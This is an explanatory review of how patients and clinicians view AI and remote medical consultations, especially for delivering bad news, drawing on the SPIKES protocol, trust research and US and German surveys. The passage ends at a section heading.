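# AI Medical Consultations and Bad News: What Patients and Clinicians Accept, and Why Trust Falls

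## What an AI consultation is, and what counts as bad news

An AI consultation is a medical conversation in which the patient talks or types to a software system, either instead of a clinician or before seeing one. Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026) note in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* that such systems already help with patient education, mental health, long-term illness and early diagnosis. Patients and clinicians welcome them for some conversations and resist them for others, most of all when the news is bad. Part of that resistance may have little to do with AI, because people also dislike hearing grave news through a screen from a human clinician, as a case from California shows.

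In March 2019 Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and dying of chronic lung disease, was in intensive care at the Kaiser Permanente Medical Center in Fremont. A nurse said a doctor would be making his rounds. Then a robot rolled in, and a doctor on its screen told Quintana over live video that he had no lung left to work with and would probably die within days. Quintana's granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, had expected a routine visit, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he’s dying; hospital defends telemedicine*. He was hard of hearing in his right ear and the robot could not get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the doctor's words to him. His wife of 58 years was not there, Wilharm told the BBC in an interview included in RNZ's *Robot video-link death diagnosis* (2019). Quintana died two days after an ambulance brought him to the hospital.

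The hospital replied that the video visit followed earlier visits by physicians and had not delivered the initial diagnosis. It said its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during remote consultations, but Wilharm remembers only herself and her grandfather being there. Quintana's daughter Catherine said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine", although a human doctor did deliver it, from another room. She told reporters in CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* that she did not object to the technology for "more casual medical information", and she also thought the doctor had no bedside manner. The family may have objected to the distance, the robot or the doctor's tone, and one case cannot separate these, but AI was not the cause because a doctor delivered the news.

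Steve Pantilat, then head of palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Review-Journal's reporter that video meetings can be warm and that doctors sometimes lack compassion in person. MDedge's *Communicating Bad News to Patients*, a brief summary that names no studies, likewise suggests that how bad news is delivered may matter more than the medium. If they are right, some of the apparent distrust of AI in the surveys is distrust of badly run remote conversations.

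### Five formats and three roles

Studies in this field mostly compare the same five consultation formats. Mayer, Mahal and colleagues (2024) asked 1,009 people about them in *User preferences and trust in hypothetical analog, digitalized and AI-based medical consultation*, and *When Digital Fits and When Human Matters* (2026) covers the same formats with 934 German adults. All the formats except the face-to-face meeting are digitalised, but only the chatbot and the avatar (a moving human figure that speaks to the patient) involve AI.

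| Format | Who answers | What reaches the patient | What the other side can pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | A doctor | Voice, face, body, touch | Whatever the patient shows |
| Video call | A doctor | Voice and face on a screen | Voice, and whatever the camera frames |
| Written exchange | A doctor | Text | Typed words |
| Chatbot | Software | Text | Typed words |
| Avatar | Software | Artificial voice and animated figure | Speech, and expressions if the system has a camera and can interpret them |

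The written exchange and the chatbot use the same channel, so if patients react differently to them, the likely reason is who or what is answering. A comparison between a doctor across a desk and an avatar is much harder to interpret, because the partner, the distance and the channel all change together. Mayer and colleagues analysed their 2024 data by "level of digitalization", which is convenient for the statistics but puts distance and AI on one scale.

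Swedish primary care patients already consult doctors in writing. In *Telemedicine consultations with physicians in Swedish primary care*, one patient liked chat because it was more anonymous, while others said video made them feel safe.

AI consultations differ in the AI's job as well as in their format. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, distinguish software that supports a doctor's decision from software that replaces the doctor, so that the patient talks to a chatbot alone. Software that prepares for the visit falls between the two. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes one such system, which uses large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to take a patient's history (anamnesis). The program asks when a symptom began, how long it has lasted and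 what comes with it, and stops only when it has filled every required field. Its designers bar it from diagnosing, interpreting or recommending anything. This also bars it from deliberately breaking bad news, though it could still do so by accident.

The arrangement in *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* reversed the one in Fremont, where a machine delivered a human's words. Software on a tablet composed the questions, and a nurse read them aloud word for word and entered the patient's answers. Patients who liked the conversation may have been responding to the nurse.

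AI can also assist the clinician without addressing the patient. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* covers ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft notes for the clinician to review and approve. This is not an AI consultation, because the patient still deals with the clinician. Scribes are still relevant because a patient who learns that software was involved in the visit may think differently of the doctor.

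### Bad news and the six steps of SPIKES

*SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) adopts a definition of bad news as information that "adversely and seriously affects an individual's view of his or her future". Its example is a woman with back pain who expects to hear that she has strained a muscle and learns instead that her breast cancer has returned. A patient who had feared a recurrence would hear the same words differently. In the training video *Breaking Bad News*, Buckman says that a doctor cannot tell how bad the news is without some idea of what the patient expects. A program that sorts test results by their laboratory values presumably cannot tell either.

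Bad news also includes more than a diagnosis. Baile and colleagues asked cancer specialists at a 1998 symposium which task they found hardest. About 45% chose discussing the end of active treatment and the start of palliative care, which aims at comfort. Only 4% chose discussing a diagnosis. Kellermann, Wetterauer and colleagues write in *The waiting room of uncertainty* (2025) that waiting for possible bad news can upset patients more than getting it. They screened 1,020 articles for digital tools to help cancer patients through the wait and found none.

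Baile and colleagues proposed SPIKES, a protocol that breaks the conversation into six steps. The sample lines below for the middle four steps are theirs, and the lines for Setting and Strategy illustrate their advice.

1. Setting. The clinician finds a private place, sits down, silences the pager and asks whom the patient wants present. "Would you like your wife to be here for this?"
2. Perception. The clinician asks before telling: "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" The answer exposes misunderstandings, and sometimes denial.
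3. Invitation. The clinician finds out how much the patient wants to know. "How would you like me to give the information about the test results?" Buckman puts outright refusals at perhaps half a percent. Those patients get an offer to talk to a relative, and answers later if they ask.
4. Knowledge. A warning comes first: "Unfortunately I've got some bad news to tell you." The facts follow in plain words and small pieces, with a check after each that the patient understands.
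5. Emotion. The clinician watches for a reaction, works out what it is and what caused it, allows a pause, and then makes the connection aloud. "I can tell you weren't expecting to hear this."
6. Strategy and summary. The clinician asks whether the patient can face planning yet, sets out the options and corrects misunderstandings. "Do you feel ready to talk about what we do next?"

The steps differ in how much they depend on reading the patient's reaction. Setting hardly depends on it. Perception and Invitation need an answer in words, which a patient can type. From Knowledge onward, the clinician has to watch as well as listen, because Buckman wants doctors to deal with emotion as soon as it appears, even if they are still explaining the facts. The Emotion step depends entirely on reading the patient. Strategy depends on it in part, since a patient who says "yes, go on" may clearly not be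 ready.

Silence is probably the hardest response for a text system to handle. Baile and colleagues advise a doctor whose patient is silent to ask an open question before offering sympathy, but that doctor can at least see the patient's face. In a chat window, silence might mean that the patient is crying or has gone to phone a sister. Video falls between text and a meeting in person. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, warn that video can lose nonverbal cues and recommend deliberate pauses and more expressive movement to compensate.

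Doctors also find it hard to respond to emotion. At the 1998 symposium, 52% of respondents expected Emotion to be the most difficult step. Only 7% chose Knowledge, the step of passing on facts, which is what a chatbot does most naturally.

SPIKES should be used as a standard with some caution. Baile and colleagues say they did not derive it wholly from empirical data, and after their workshops they measured doctors' confidence, not patients' experience. In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, patients thought the protocol could build trust and prevent misunderstandings, but some feared that sticking to a strict script would alienate doctor and patient. Still, the protocol gives a usable list of what the person breaking bad news has to do. By that list, the visit to Quintana had already failed at Setting, because his wife was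 elsewhere and his bad ear was towards the speaker. A doctor at the bedside could also have come without waiting for his wife, but would have moved to the side of his good ear.

### Trust, and three things easily confused with it

Trust here means willingness to rely on a person or system while vulnerable to its errors or indifference. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) divide trust into competence, benevolence (goodwill) and integrity (honesty), as is usual in the social sciences. Patients rated statements about competence, such as "I trust this physician's judgment about this medical problem," and about benevolence, such as "This physician really cares about me as a person." For integrity, they said whether they expected the physician to admit a mistake.

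Other researchers divide trust differently. *Measuring trust in one's physician* sorts the contents of six measures into ten dimensions, with fidelity (being on the patient's side) at the core. *Building Trust in a Newly Established Physician–Patient Relationship* notes that no definition is universally accepted, though most include vulnerability and an expectation that the other party will act well.

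The three parts also overlap more in people's answers than in theory. When Zondag and colleagues checked whether the answers fell into three clusters, they found two, and only one after they dropped three ambiguous questions. Patients who thought the doctor skilled tended to think the doctor kind and honest too. It is doubtful that this holds for chatbots. A patient could easily believe that a chatbot is medically competent but find it rather silly to ask whether it cares about them as a person. A single trust score for a chatbot might therefore mean something different from the same score for a doctor.

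Acceptance means being willing to use a format or judging it appropriate. Someone with a fever at two in the morning may accept a chatbot because nothing else is open, but trust it very little. *When Digital Fits and When Human Matters* measures acceptance and trust separately, with one rating for how appropriate each format is and another for trust in the diagnosis. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,000 US adults, also treats trusting a medical AI and choosing it as separate outcomes.

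Preference is comparative, so a person who prefers human doctors and ranks the avatar last of five can still be willing to use it. In their 2024 survey, Mayer and colleagues collected two preferences and nearly ten trust ratings from each participant, and analysed preference and trust in separate models. *As good as physicians* explains that satisfaction concerns care the patient has already had, while trust involves an expectation about what the clinician will do next. High satisfaction with a chatbot that took a history is therefore weak evidence that patients would trust it with a biopsy result.

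### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are cheap and reach many people. They can show how opinions differ and which attitudes go together, but most respondents are judging something they have never done.

A vignette study asks people to judge a described situation that they have not lived through. A well-designed one is an experiment. In April 2019, Zondag and colleagues sent members of a Utrecht hospital's patient panel one of two stories, about a newborn with a possible blood infection or an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. Participants were randomly assigned a version in which the doctor decided alone or one in which the doctor used a computer system. Because only that detail varied within each story, a difference in trust between the groups could be attributed to the computer. But a vignette cannot make people feel the fear they would feel in the real situation. When the researchers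 first tested the stories on 36 people, participants rated how well they could put themselves in the situation at 5.7 out of 7 for the arthritis story but only 4.6 for the newborn story. The more serious situation was harder to imagine, which is a limitation when researchers use vignettes to study bad news.

A Wizard of Oz study comes closer to a real AI consultation. Participants talk to what they believe is a machine, but a person secretly controls it. For their 2026 paper, Mayer and colleagues had 163 healthy volunteers in Heidelberg hear from a doctor or an apparent AI that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The volunteers knew that the genetic test was pretend, but those in the AI groups did not know that a researcher was choosing the AI's lines. With this design, researchers can study how people respond when they believe they are talking to an AI,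 using a consistent script and avoiding software errors. However, they could not isolate the effect of that belief. The volunteers met a doctor in the room, a doctor on video, a chatbot or an avatar, and these differ in channel and social presence as well as in who seems to be talking. Mayer and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which difference produced an effect. They also cannot learn from this design how patients cope with software errors. The sessions took place in 2022, before most people had used a large language model, and the researchers expect that the public would feel more positive now.

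Field trials test working software with real patients, and the best of them assign patients at random to the software or to usual care. They can measure the actual time taken, the errors made and what patients do afterwards. But their results also depend on local arrangements, such as the nurse with the tablet, and they can only test what a clinic is willing to try. Mayer and colleagues defend their simulation on the ground that it let them study a devastating conversation without exposing patients to an unproven way of holding it. For this ethical reason, researchers tend to study the gravest conversations in simulations, where they have to rely on results from healthy volunteers, who have much less to lose than patients.

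## What patients and clinicians say they would accept

In a November 2026 Gallup poll, more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, adds that patients are growing more comfortable with such tools. Gallup also surveyed primary care clinicians, and only 36% believed that their patients were comfortable. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups, which implies that about 56% of patients were comfortable.

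Clinicians may well underestimate their patients' acceptance of AI, but the size of the gap means little unless both groups were considering the same use of it. Yesil states the condition of clinician oversight for the public's answers but not for the clinicians'. A doctor who hears "AI-driven decisions" could easily picture software acting alone, which few patients want. If the doctors pictured that, their guess of 36% may even have been too high.

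The 36% also does not measure how comfortable clinicians are with AI. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) presents the poll as a comparison of the two groups' comfort, which is a different claim. A doctor who uses AI every day can still assume that patients would hate it. Yesil reports that 89% of the providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks such as checking medications, gathering symptoms and drafting paperwork.

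Yesil concludes that poor training and badly designed workflows hold back adoption, not patients' fear of the technology. The poll only weakly supports the claim about fear, because someone can be comfortable with supervised AI and still be afraid of AI, and another large survey found a good deal of discomfort.

### Why Gallup found comfort and Pew found discomfort

Two weeks before the Gallup story, the Pew Research Center published what looks like the opposite result. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 30% would be comfortable, and 10% were not sure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

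Gallup's version gives AI a bigger role, since the AI makes the decision, while in Pew's version a doctor only uses AI. More people still accepted Gallup's version, most likely because it specified that a clinician could overrule the software. Pew's respondents had to imagine what the doctor would do with the AI's answer, and many may have imagined a doctor who goes along with it.

Two polls can differ for reasons other than oversight, but Pew also tested oversight within a single survey. Yam and colleagues asked people whether they would accept AI doing each of eight healthcare tasks alone, would accept it with a final human review, or wanted AI to have no part in it. For translating for a patient, 52% wanted human review, 26% would let AI work alone and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more would accept AI analysing or explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the work. Deciding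 insurance claims was the least popular task for AI, with 46% wanting no AI and 5% willing to let it decide alone. People were similarly reluctant to let AI make a diagnosis on its own.

These answers probably overstate how much thought people have given to oversight, because human review is the middle of three options and appeals to anyone without a firm view. But the appeal of a middle option doesn't explain why so few people would let AI act alone on the tasks with the most at stake, when many more would let it translate alone.

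Other American polls give different figures. Medical Economics covered one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and AuntMinnie covered another by Ohio State University's medical center in *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure of all.

| Poll | What people had to picture | Comfortable or open |
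|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vaidya | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can override | Over half |
| Ohio State, in AuntMinnie | AI as part of their care | 42% |
| Annenberg, in Medical Economics | Physicians using AI instead of relying solely on their experience | 36% |
| Pew, in Yam and colleagues | Their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | About 25% |

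Wording can't explain all of this. Annenberg's question sounds the least inviting because it seems to set AI against the doctor's experience, yet it drew slightly more support than Pew's. It can also be read as adding AI to that experience, which is a more appealing idea. A concrete example also seems to increase support. In a survey described in Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026), most Americans hesitated to let AI diagnose on its own but were more optimistic about AI that helps clinicians detect cancer. However, the cancer example also involves a clinician, so the difference may not be due only to naming a specific use.

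The answers vary so much that any single percentage for how many patients "accept AI" is nearly meaningless. Their relative order is more reliable, with people more willing to accept AI when a clinician makes the final decision and when the decision is less serious.

### Whether attitudes are changing

The polls also show different trends. Vaidya describes growing comfort with AI, but in the Ohio State poll of 1,007 adults, the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%.

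Pew's figures for discomfort look steadier. HLTH's *60% of U.S. Adults are Uncomfortable with AI in their Healthcare* (2023) reports that Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022 and found 60% uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. In 2026, discomfort was still 60%, but comfort had fallen nine points to 30%. The 2022 answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody can have answered "not sure", whereas 10% did in 2026. Some people who would once have said they were comfortable, for lack of a better answer, may now be saying they don't know.

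The same caution applies to a change in the other direction. In 2022, 57% thought that using AI for diagnosis and treatment would worsen the relationship between patients and providers, according to MobiHealthNews' *Survey*. By 2026 that had fallen to 47%. Some of the pessimists may have become unsure rather than optimistic, since between 22% and 32% of people in the newer survey were unsure about AI's effects on relationships, privacy, access and the like.

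### Who is least comfortable

Women are more wary than men. In Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026), which breaks Pew's answers down by group, 65% of women and 54% of men were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI. In a multinational survey of hospital patients published in 2025, men and people who knew more about AI also viewed it more favourably. In that survey, 43.6% of patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, a question closer to the subject of bad news than most surveys ask.

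Contrary to the usual expectation, more adults under 30 are uncomfortable (68%) than adults 65 and over (57%). Yam and colleagues found that 45% of adults under 30 expect AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. Medical Economics links familiarity with AI to greater comfort, but young adults are less comfortable despite being fairly familiar with it. Perhaps familiarity helps only when the experience has been good, or perhaps young people's worries about AI in general, including its effect on jobs, affect their answers about medicine.

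The pattern by income is more troubling because lower-income adults are less comfortable with AI but more likely to turn to it because they cannot pay for a doctor. Comfort is 43% among higher-income adults and 22% among lower-income adults, according to the Fingerlakes1.com article *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup and West Health survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

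Many people use AI for health information without trusting it. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Even so, 14% said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of its advice.

All of these surveys may miss the people with the strongest objections. Pew recruits its panel by post from random addresses, and 86% of the members it sampled for this survey replied. But Pasquini's *Methodology* (2026) puts the response rate at 3% after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Nearly all the respondents answered online. Weighting corrects for differences in age, education and so on, but it can't fully correct for having too few people who dislike screens.

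### Patients want to know, and they worry about the relationship

Pew asked the same 3,488 people whether doctors should tell them about AI. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), by Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 72% call it extremely or very important. The demand varies with the task, although it never falls below half:

| Task | Should be told | Need not be told |
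|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% |

People rate explaining a lab result almost the same as making a diagnosis. Patients apparently don't see explanation as a minor task of putting a finding into plain English, though a software designer might. Experiments are needed to learn how patients would react once told, because survey answers can't show this. It is also easy to say yes to more information in a survey.

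When patients were asked whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Over half thought they had little or no say in its use, and 63% wanted more. Patients who don't know that AI is involved have little reason to bring it up, so doctors have to guess from the few who do. This may help to explain the clinicians' poor guesses in the Gallup poll.

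Many people evidently think that AI could make medicine more accurate but also colder. In the 2022 Pew survey, 40% thought AI would reduce providers' mistakes, while 57% expected it to damage the relationship between patients and providers. In 2026, 37% expected better health outcomes and only 10% a better relationship with their doctor. In the terms of the trust research, people more readily credit AI with competence than with benevolence, and a more accurate model would not make them think it more benevolent.

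Only 26% of the public had high confidence in how doctors handle AI, while 34% had some and 25% had little or none. Insurers, AI companies and government did worse, with at least half expressing little or no confidence in each. Patients may want a doctor's oversight partly because they trust the alternatives even less.

### What clinicians would hand over

Doctors have taken up AI quickly for their own work. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026, for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. More than 80% use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and over three-quarters think it gives them an advantage in caring for patients. The rise since 2023 is too large to dismiss, although doctors interested enough in AI to answer the survey may use it more than their colleagues.

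Clinicians are keenest to hand over documentation and summarising to AI. Nearly 40% already use it to summarise research and standards of care, and seven in ten think it could automate clinical and administrative tasks that contribute to burnout. Most of this work doesn't involve the software speaking to patients. A doctor can use AI enthusiastically and still not want an avatar to explain a biopsy, so high adoption figures are poor evidence of support for AI consultations.

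Physicians' worries resemble the public's. Two-fifths of the physicians are as concerned about AI as they are excited by it, and physicians worry most about patient privacy and the relationship between patient and physician. In the Pew survey, 51% of the public expected AI to worsen the privacy of health information, and 47% expected it to harm that relationship.

Doctors also fear losing their skills. The association reports that 88% are concerned about this, a figure that includes the "mildly" concerned. Physicians with less than ten years in practice worry more. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to clinicians, reports its own survey in *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. In it, 74% of clinicians and 68% of patients named the loss of clinical skills as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. Those skills could include talking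 to frightened people. If chatbots take the easy conversations, young doctors could have less practice for the hard ones, though neither survey asked about that.

Clinicians worry about liability in a way that patients don't. Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor's Bag* describes a survey of more than 1,200 primary care clinicians in late 2024. Nearly 70% wanted legal protection before they would trust AI tools, and 64% wanted to learn about the legal and malpractice risks. The physicians in the American Medical Association's survey also wanted clear rules on who is liable for errors, proof that the tools are safe and effective (88%), and assurances about data privacy (86%).

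Patients are comfortable if a clinician can overrule the AI, but a clinician with that power is an obvious person to blame when the AI is wrong. Clinicians may also feel unsafe overruling the AI, in case it turns out to have been right. This arrangement therefore puts more of the risk on clinicians, who might reasonably refuse it without legal protection.

Many of the clinicians overseeing AI are also unprepared. According to Yesil's account of the Gallup poll, only 20% of providers had received formal training on AI tools, and in the Rock Health survey 81% wanted more training before they would fully trust the tools. A patient who accepts an AI's decision because a doctor will check it probably assumes the doctor knows how the software tends to fail, but at the moment the doctor often doesn't.

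### Where the two sides disagree

Patients and clinicians agree on the main condition, which is that a human validates what AI produces. About 90% of both groups wanted this in the Wolters Kluwer survey. The company has an interest in that result because it sells to the people who would do the validating, but findings from Pew and Gallup point the same way.

Patients and clinicians differ over routine contact. *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, also from Wolters Kluwer, reports that 63% of patients would accept AI answering their emails. It warns that patients and clinicians may disagree about some of the uses that health systems want most. Patients want speed and easy access. A doctor might see the same emails as part of caring for someone, or as a place where a patient mentions in passing a symptom that turns out to matter.

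Patients and physicians disagree most about using AI to interpret test results. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey assume that their patients use AI, and most don't mind them asking it general questions about health or medication. But nearly half would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Patients already use AI in similar ways. In the West Health and Gallup survey, 44% of recent users had asked AI to interpret medical information and 38% had used it to research a diagnosis or condition.

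The physicians and the Pew respondents disagree partly because they were considering different situations. The physicians were considering patients who read a result alone with a chatbot, while the Pew respondents who accepted AI explanations mostly wanted a human to review them. Many doctors might accept reviewed explanations too. The remaining disagreement is about patients who don't wait for the review. The doctors have reason to worry about them, since 11% of recent users said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. But 46% of people who had used AI for health said it made them more confident when talking to a provider. And 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, so a warning from doctors is unlikely to stop them.

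Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, told PBS that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, but that AI should be a tool and not a stand-in for medical care.

### Making a diagnosis and delivering it

Nearly all of these questions are about who makes the diagnosis. Who should tell the patient is a separate question, and people could easily answer it differently. Someone might be glad to have software read a scan, because it may spot a tumour that a tired radiologist would miss, and still want a person to deliver the news. Someone else might distrust the software's reading but prefer to see the result privately on a screen before facing anyone. Both would struggle to answer a question about being "comfortable with AI" in diagnosis.

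Pew's item on explaining lab results comes closer, because explaining results involves the patient directly. But a lab result can be anything from slightly raised cholesterol to the first sign of leukaemia, and respondents probably had milder results in mind. The American Medical Association's item on pathology results probably brought more serious ones to mind, because a pathology report is often where a cancer diagnosis first appears in writing. That may be one reason so many physicians answered "never".

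Most of the clinicians in these surveys are also not the ones who deliver the worst news. Gallup and Rock Health surveyed primary care clinicians, and the American Medical Association groups its respondents under broad headings such as "medical specialties", so oncologists' answers can't be separated from dermatologists'. Palliative care doctors, who tell people every week that treatment has stopped working, might be more protective of that conversation than other physicians, or quicker to see which parts of it a machine could take over.

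The West Health and Gallup study provides the most direct evidence among the surveys of the public. According to West Health's announcement of the results (2026), most people who already use AI for their health still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations. That fits the pattern of the other polls, but "sensitive" could mean a terminal prognosis or an embarrassing rash, and patients may want very different things in those two cases.

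## Choosing a format for routine, embarrassing and grave consultations

A patient may want privacy for an embarrassing rash and company for a terminal prognosis. Mayer and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,009 people used scenarios that varied in health risk and potential embarrassment. Participants said which of the five formats they would prefer for the conversation and how much they would trust it.

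The survey was a discrete choice experiment, in which people pick one option instead of saying yes or no to each. This makes it harder to call everything acceptable, because someone who picks the chatbot gives up the doctor. Participants made 2,018 choices and gave 9,880 trust ratings. The ratings weren't independent, since a trusting person tends to rate every format highly, so Mayer and colleagues used multilevel models to separate each person's general tendency from the effects of format and topic.

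Participants generally preferred to meet a doctor face to face, especially for bad news, but those who thought digital conversations were more efficient were more likely to prefer them. Trust was lower the more digital the consultation was, and lower for bad news and embarrassing subjects than for good news.

The efficiency result measures how efficient people believe chatbots are, not how much time chatbots save. Someone who enjoys typing to a chatbot will probably call it efficient, so the preference may also lead to the belief. Efficiency also means different things in different consultations. For a repeat prescription, it mostly means avoiding a trip. For a biopsy result, hardly anyone would mind the trip, but people might mind the wait very much, so a format that delivered the result two days sooner could be attractive.

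The comparison with good news also does not show whether bad news lowers trust or good news raises it. Good news may raise trust because people readily believe someone who tells them they are well. A scenario with neutral news would help to separate these explanations.

### Whether bad news counts against AI in particular

Trust is lower for more digital formats and lower for bad news, but these two findings don't show that bad news damages trust in AI more than trust in doctors. Bad news may lower trust by the same amount in every format (a main effect) or by more in some formats than in others (an interaction). The invented trust scores in this table, on a scale from 0 to 100, show the difference.

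| Invented example | Format | Good news | Bad news | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | Doctor, face to face | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Equal loss | Avatar | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Unequal loss | Doctor, face to face | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Unequal loss | Avatar | 55 | 35 | 20 |

In both examples, the doctor averages 75 and the avatar 45, while good news averages 65 and bad news 55. A researcher who reported only these averages would describe the two examples identically.

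A hospital would have reason to treat equal and unequal losses of trust differently, though. If the loss is equal, using the avatar lowers trust by 30 points whether the news is good or bad. A hospital that accepts this loss for cholesterol results would need another reason to refuse it for cancer results, such as the greater harm mistrust can do when a patient has to start treatment quickly. If the loss is unequal, the avatar lowers trust by 20 points for good news and 40 for bad, so the hospital could avoid much of the loss by not using the avatar for bad news.

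Mayer and colleagues report main effects of digitalisation and topic on trust. They don't report that the gap in trust between formats widens when the news is bad. Their results are therefore consistent with digitalisation reducing trust equally across topics, but they don't rule out that the loss differs by topic.

Mayer and colleagues report that people were less keen on digital formats "especially when receiving bad news". This describes an interaction between format and type of news, because a preference is a comparison between formats. If bad news made all five formats less attractive by the same amount, nobody would have a reason to switch. A stronger preference for the doctor when the news is bad means that bad news widens the gap in appeal between the doctor and the other formats.

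The survey is good evidence that bad news makes people want a human more, but weak evidence that it makes them trust AI less, because someone could believe an avatar as readily about a tumour as about cholesterol and still want a person in the room when hearing about the tumour.

Riedl and colleagues' figures allow a check on trust across medical specialties, though not for bad news. Their 1,183 participants each read 12 vignettes, which combined three partners (a doctor, a doctor using AI, or a chatbot) with four specialties. The partner accounted for 44% of the variation in trust, the specialty for 5%, and the interaction between them for about 1%. These percentages exclude stable differences between participants, so the effects look larger than they would among real patients, but the interaction is still tiny beside the effect of the partner. People trusted psychiatric consultations less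 than those in cardiology, orthopaedics or dermatology, whoever conducted them. This pattern is close to the equal-loss example.

Results from psychiatry might not apply to bad news or to a different avatar. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, people trusted a human more than an AI at triage, which determines where a patient should go and how soon. But when the AI seemed very human-like, they trusted it about as much as the human, and how much this increased their trust depended on the sensitivity of the task. A clinic therefore can't assume that results for one AI design will apply to another.

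Equal losses in points are also hard to compare. A fall from 80 to 70 removes an eighth of the trust in the doctor, while a fall from 50 to 40 removes a fifth of the trust in the avatar, and no one has shown that ten points on a questionnaire mean the same in both parts of the scale.

### Trust in the diagnosis predicts more than efficiency does

Mayer and colleagues analysed trust and preference separately in 2024, so they couldn't compare trust with efficiency as reasons for choosing a format. The follow-up, *When Digital Fits and When Human Matters*, made that comparison with 934 German adults, who considered routine and emotionally sensitive consultations in primary care. They preferred face-to-face meetings for sensitive consultations and found video and written exchanges acceptable for routine ones. They accepted the AI formats less overall, but people who trusted the diagnosis rated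 them as more appropriate.

Perceived efficiency was also associated with greater acceptance of video and AI, but trust in the diagnosis was the stronger predictor, especially for AI. This makes sense because a quick answer is no use to someone who expects it to be wrong.

A survey like this can't show that trust in the diagnosis causes acceptance, because someone who finds avatars ridiculous will probably give them low marks on both questions. A randomised experiment by Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, provides better evidence. They asked US adults to imagine their family doctor offering a choice between Dr Williams, a specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where a nurse would draw blood and an AI would do all the analysis. In some randomly assigned versions, the doctor added that studies had proved the AI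 more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing Med-X by 48%, which would turn an even split into roughly 60 to 40.

But patients don't choose on accuracy alone. Before their main experiment, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 24 patients in Tucson and told them that an AI-driven laboratory was more accurate than an oncologist. Most still chose the oncologist. In the main experiment, the odds that people chose Med-X, the AI clinic, were 27% higher if its staff included a trained counsellor who would spend 45 minutes asking about their lives and values.

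The German researchers conclude that sensitive consultations "require" face-to-face contact, but their data show only that people prefer it. The survey didn't make people give anything up to meet in person. A patient who lives three hours from the hospital might prefer a meeting in person and still choose a video call.

Their cluster analysis also sorted participants into three groups. One favoured face-to-face care, another was open to digital formats but not to AI, and a third was open to both. Cluster analysis divides people into groups even when their attitudes vary smoothly, so the boundaries may be somewhat artificial. Still, the second group suggests that objections to AI are separate from objections to remote care. No group liked AI but disliked talking to doctors through a screen. Such a group might have appeared if many people wanted a chatbot in order to avoid human doctors, although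 a small one could have been merged into a larger one.

The researchers also expected attachment to matter, but its effects were minor compared with those of trust and efficiency. Attachment anxiety is a tendency to worry that other people won't be there when needed, and attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. An anxious patient might want a doctor's reassurance, while an avoidant one might be relieved to deal with software. The researchers think attachment helps in interpreting differences between people, but it would be a poor basis for assigning patients to formats, and a clinic can more easily ask them what they want.

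### Grave subjects

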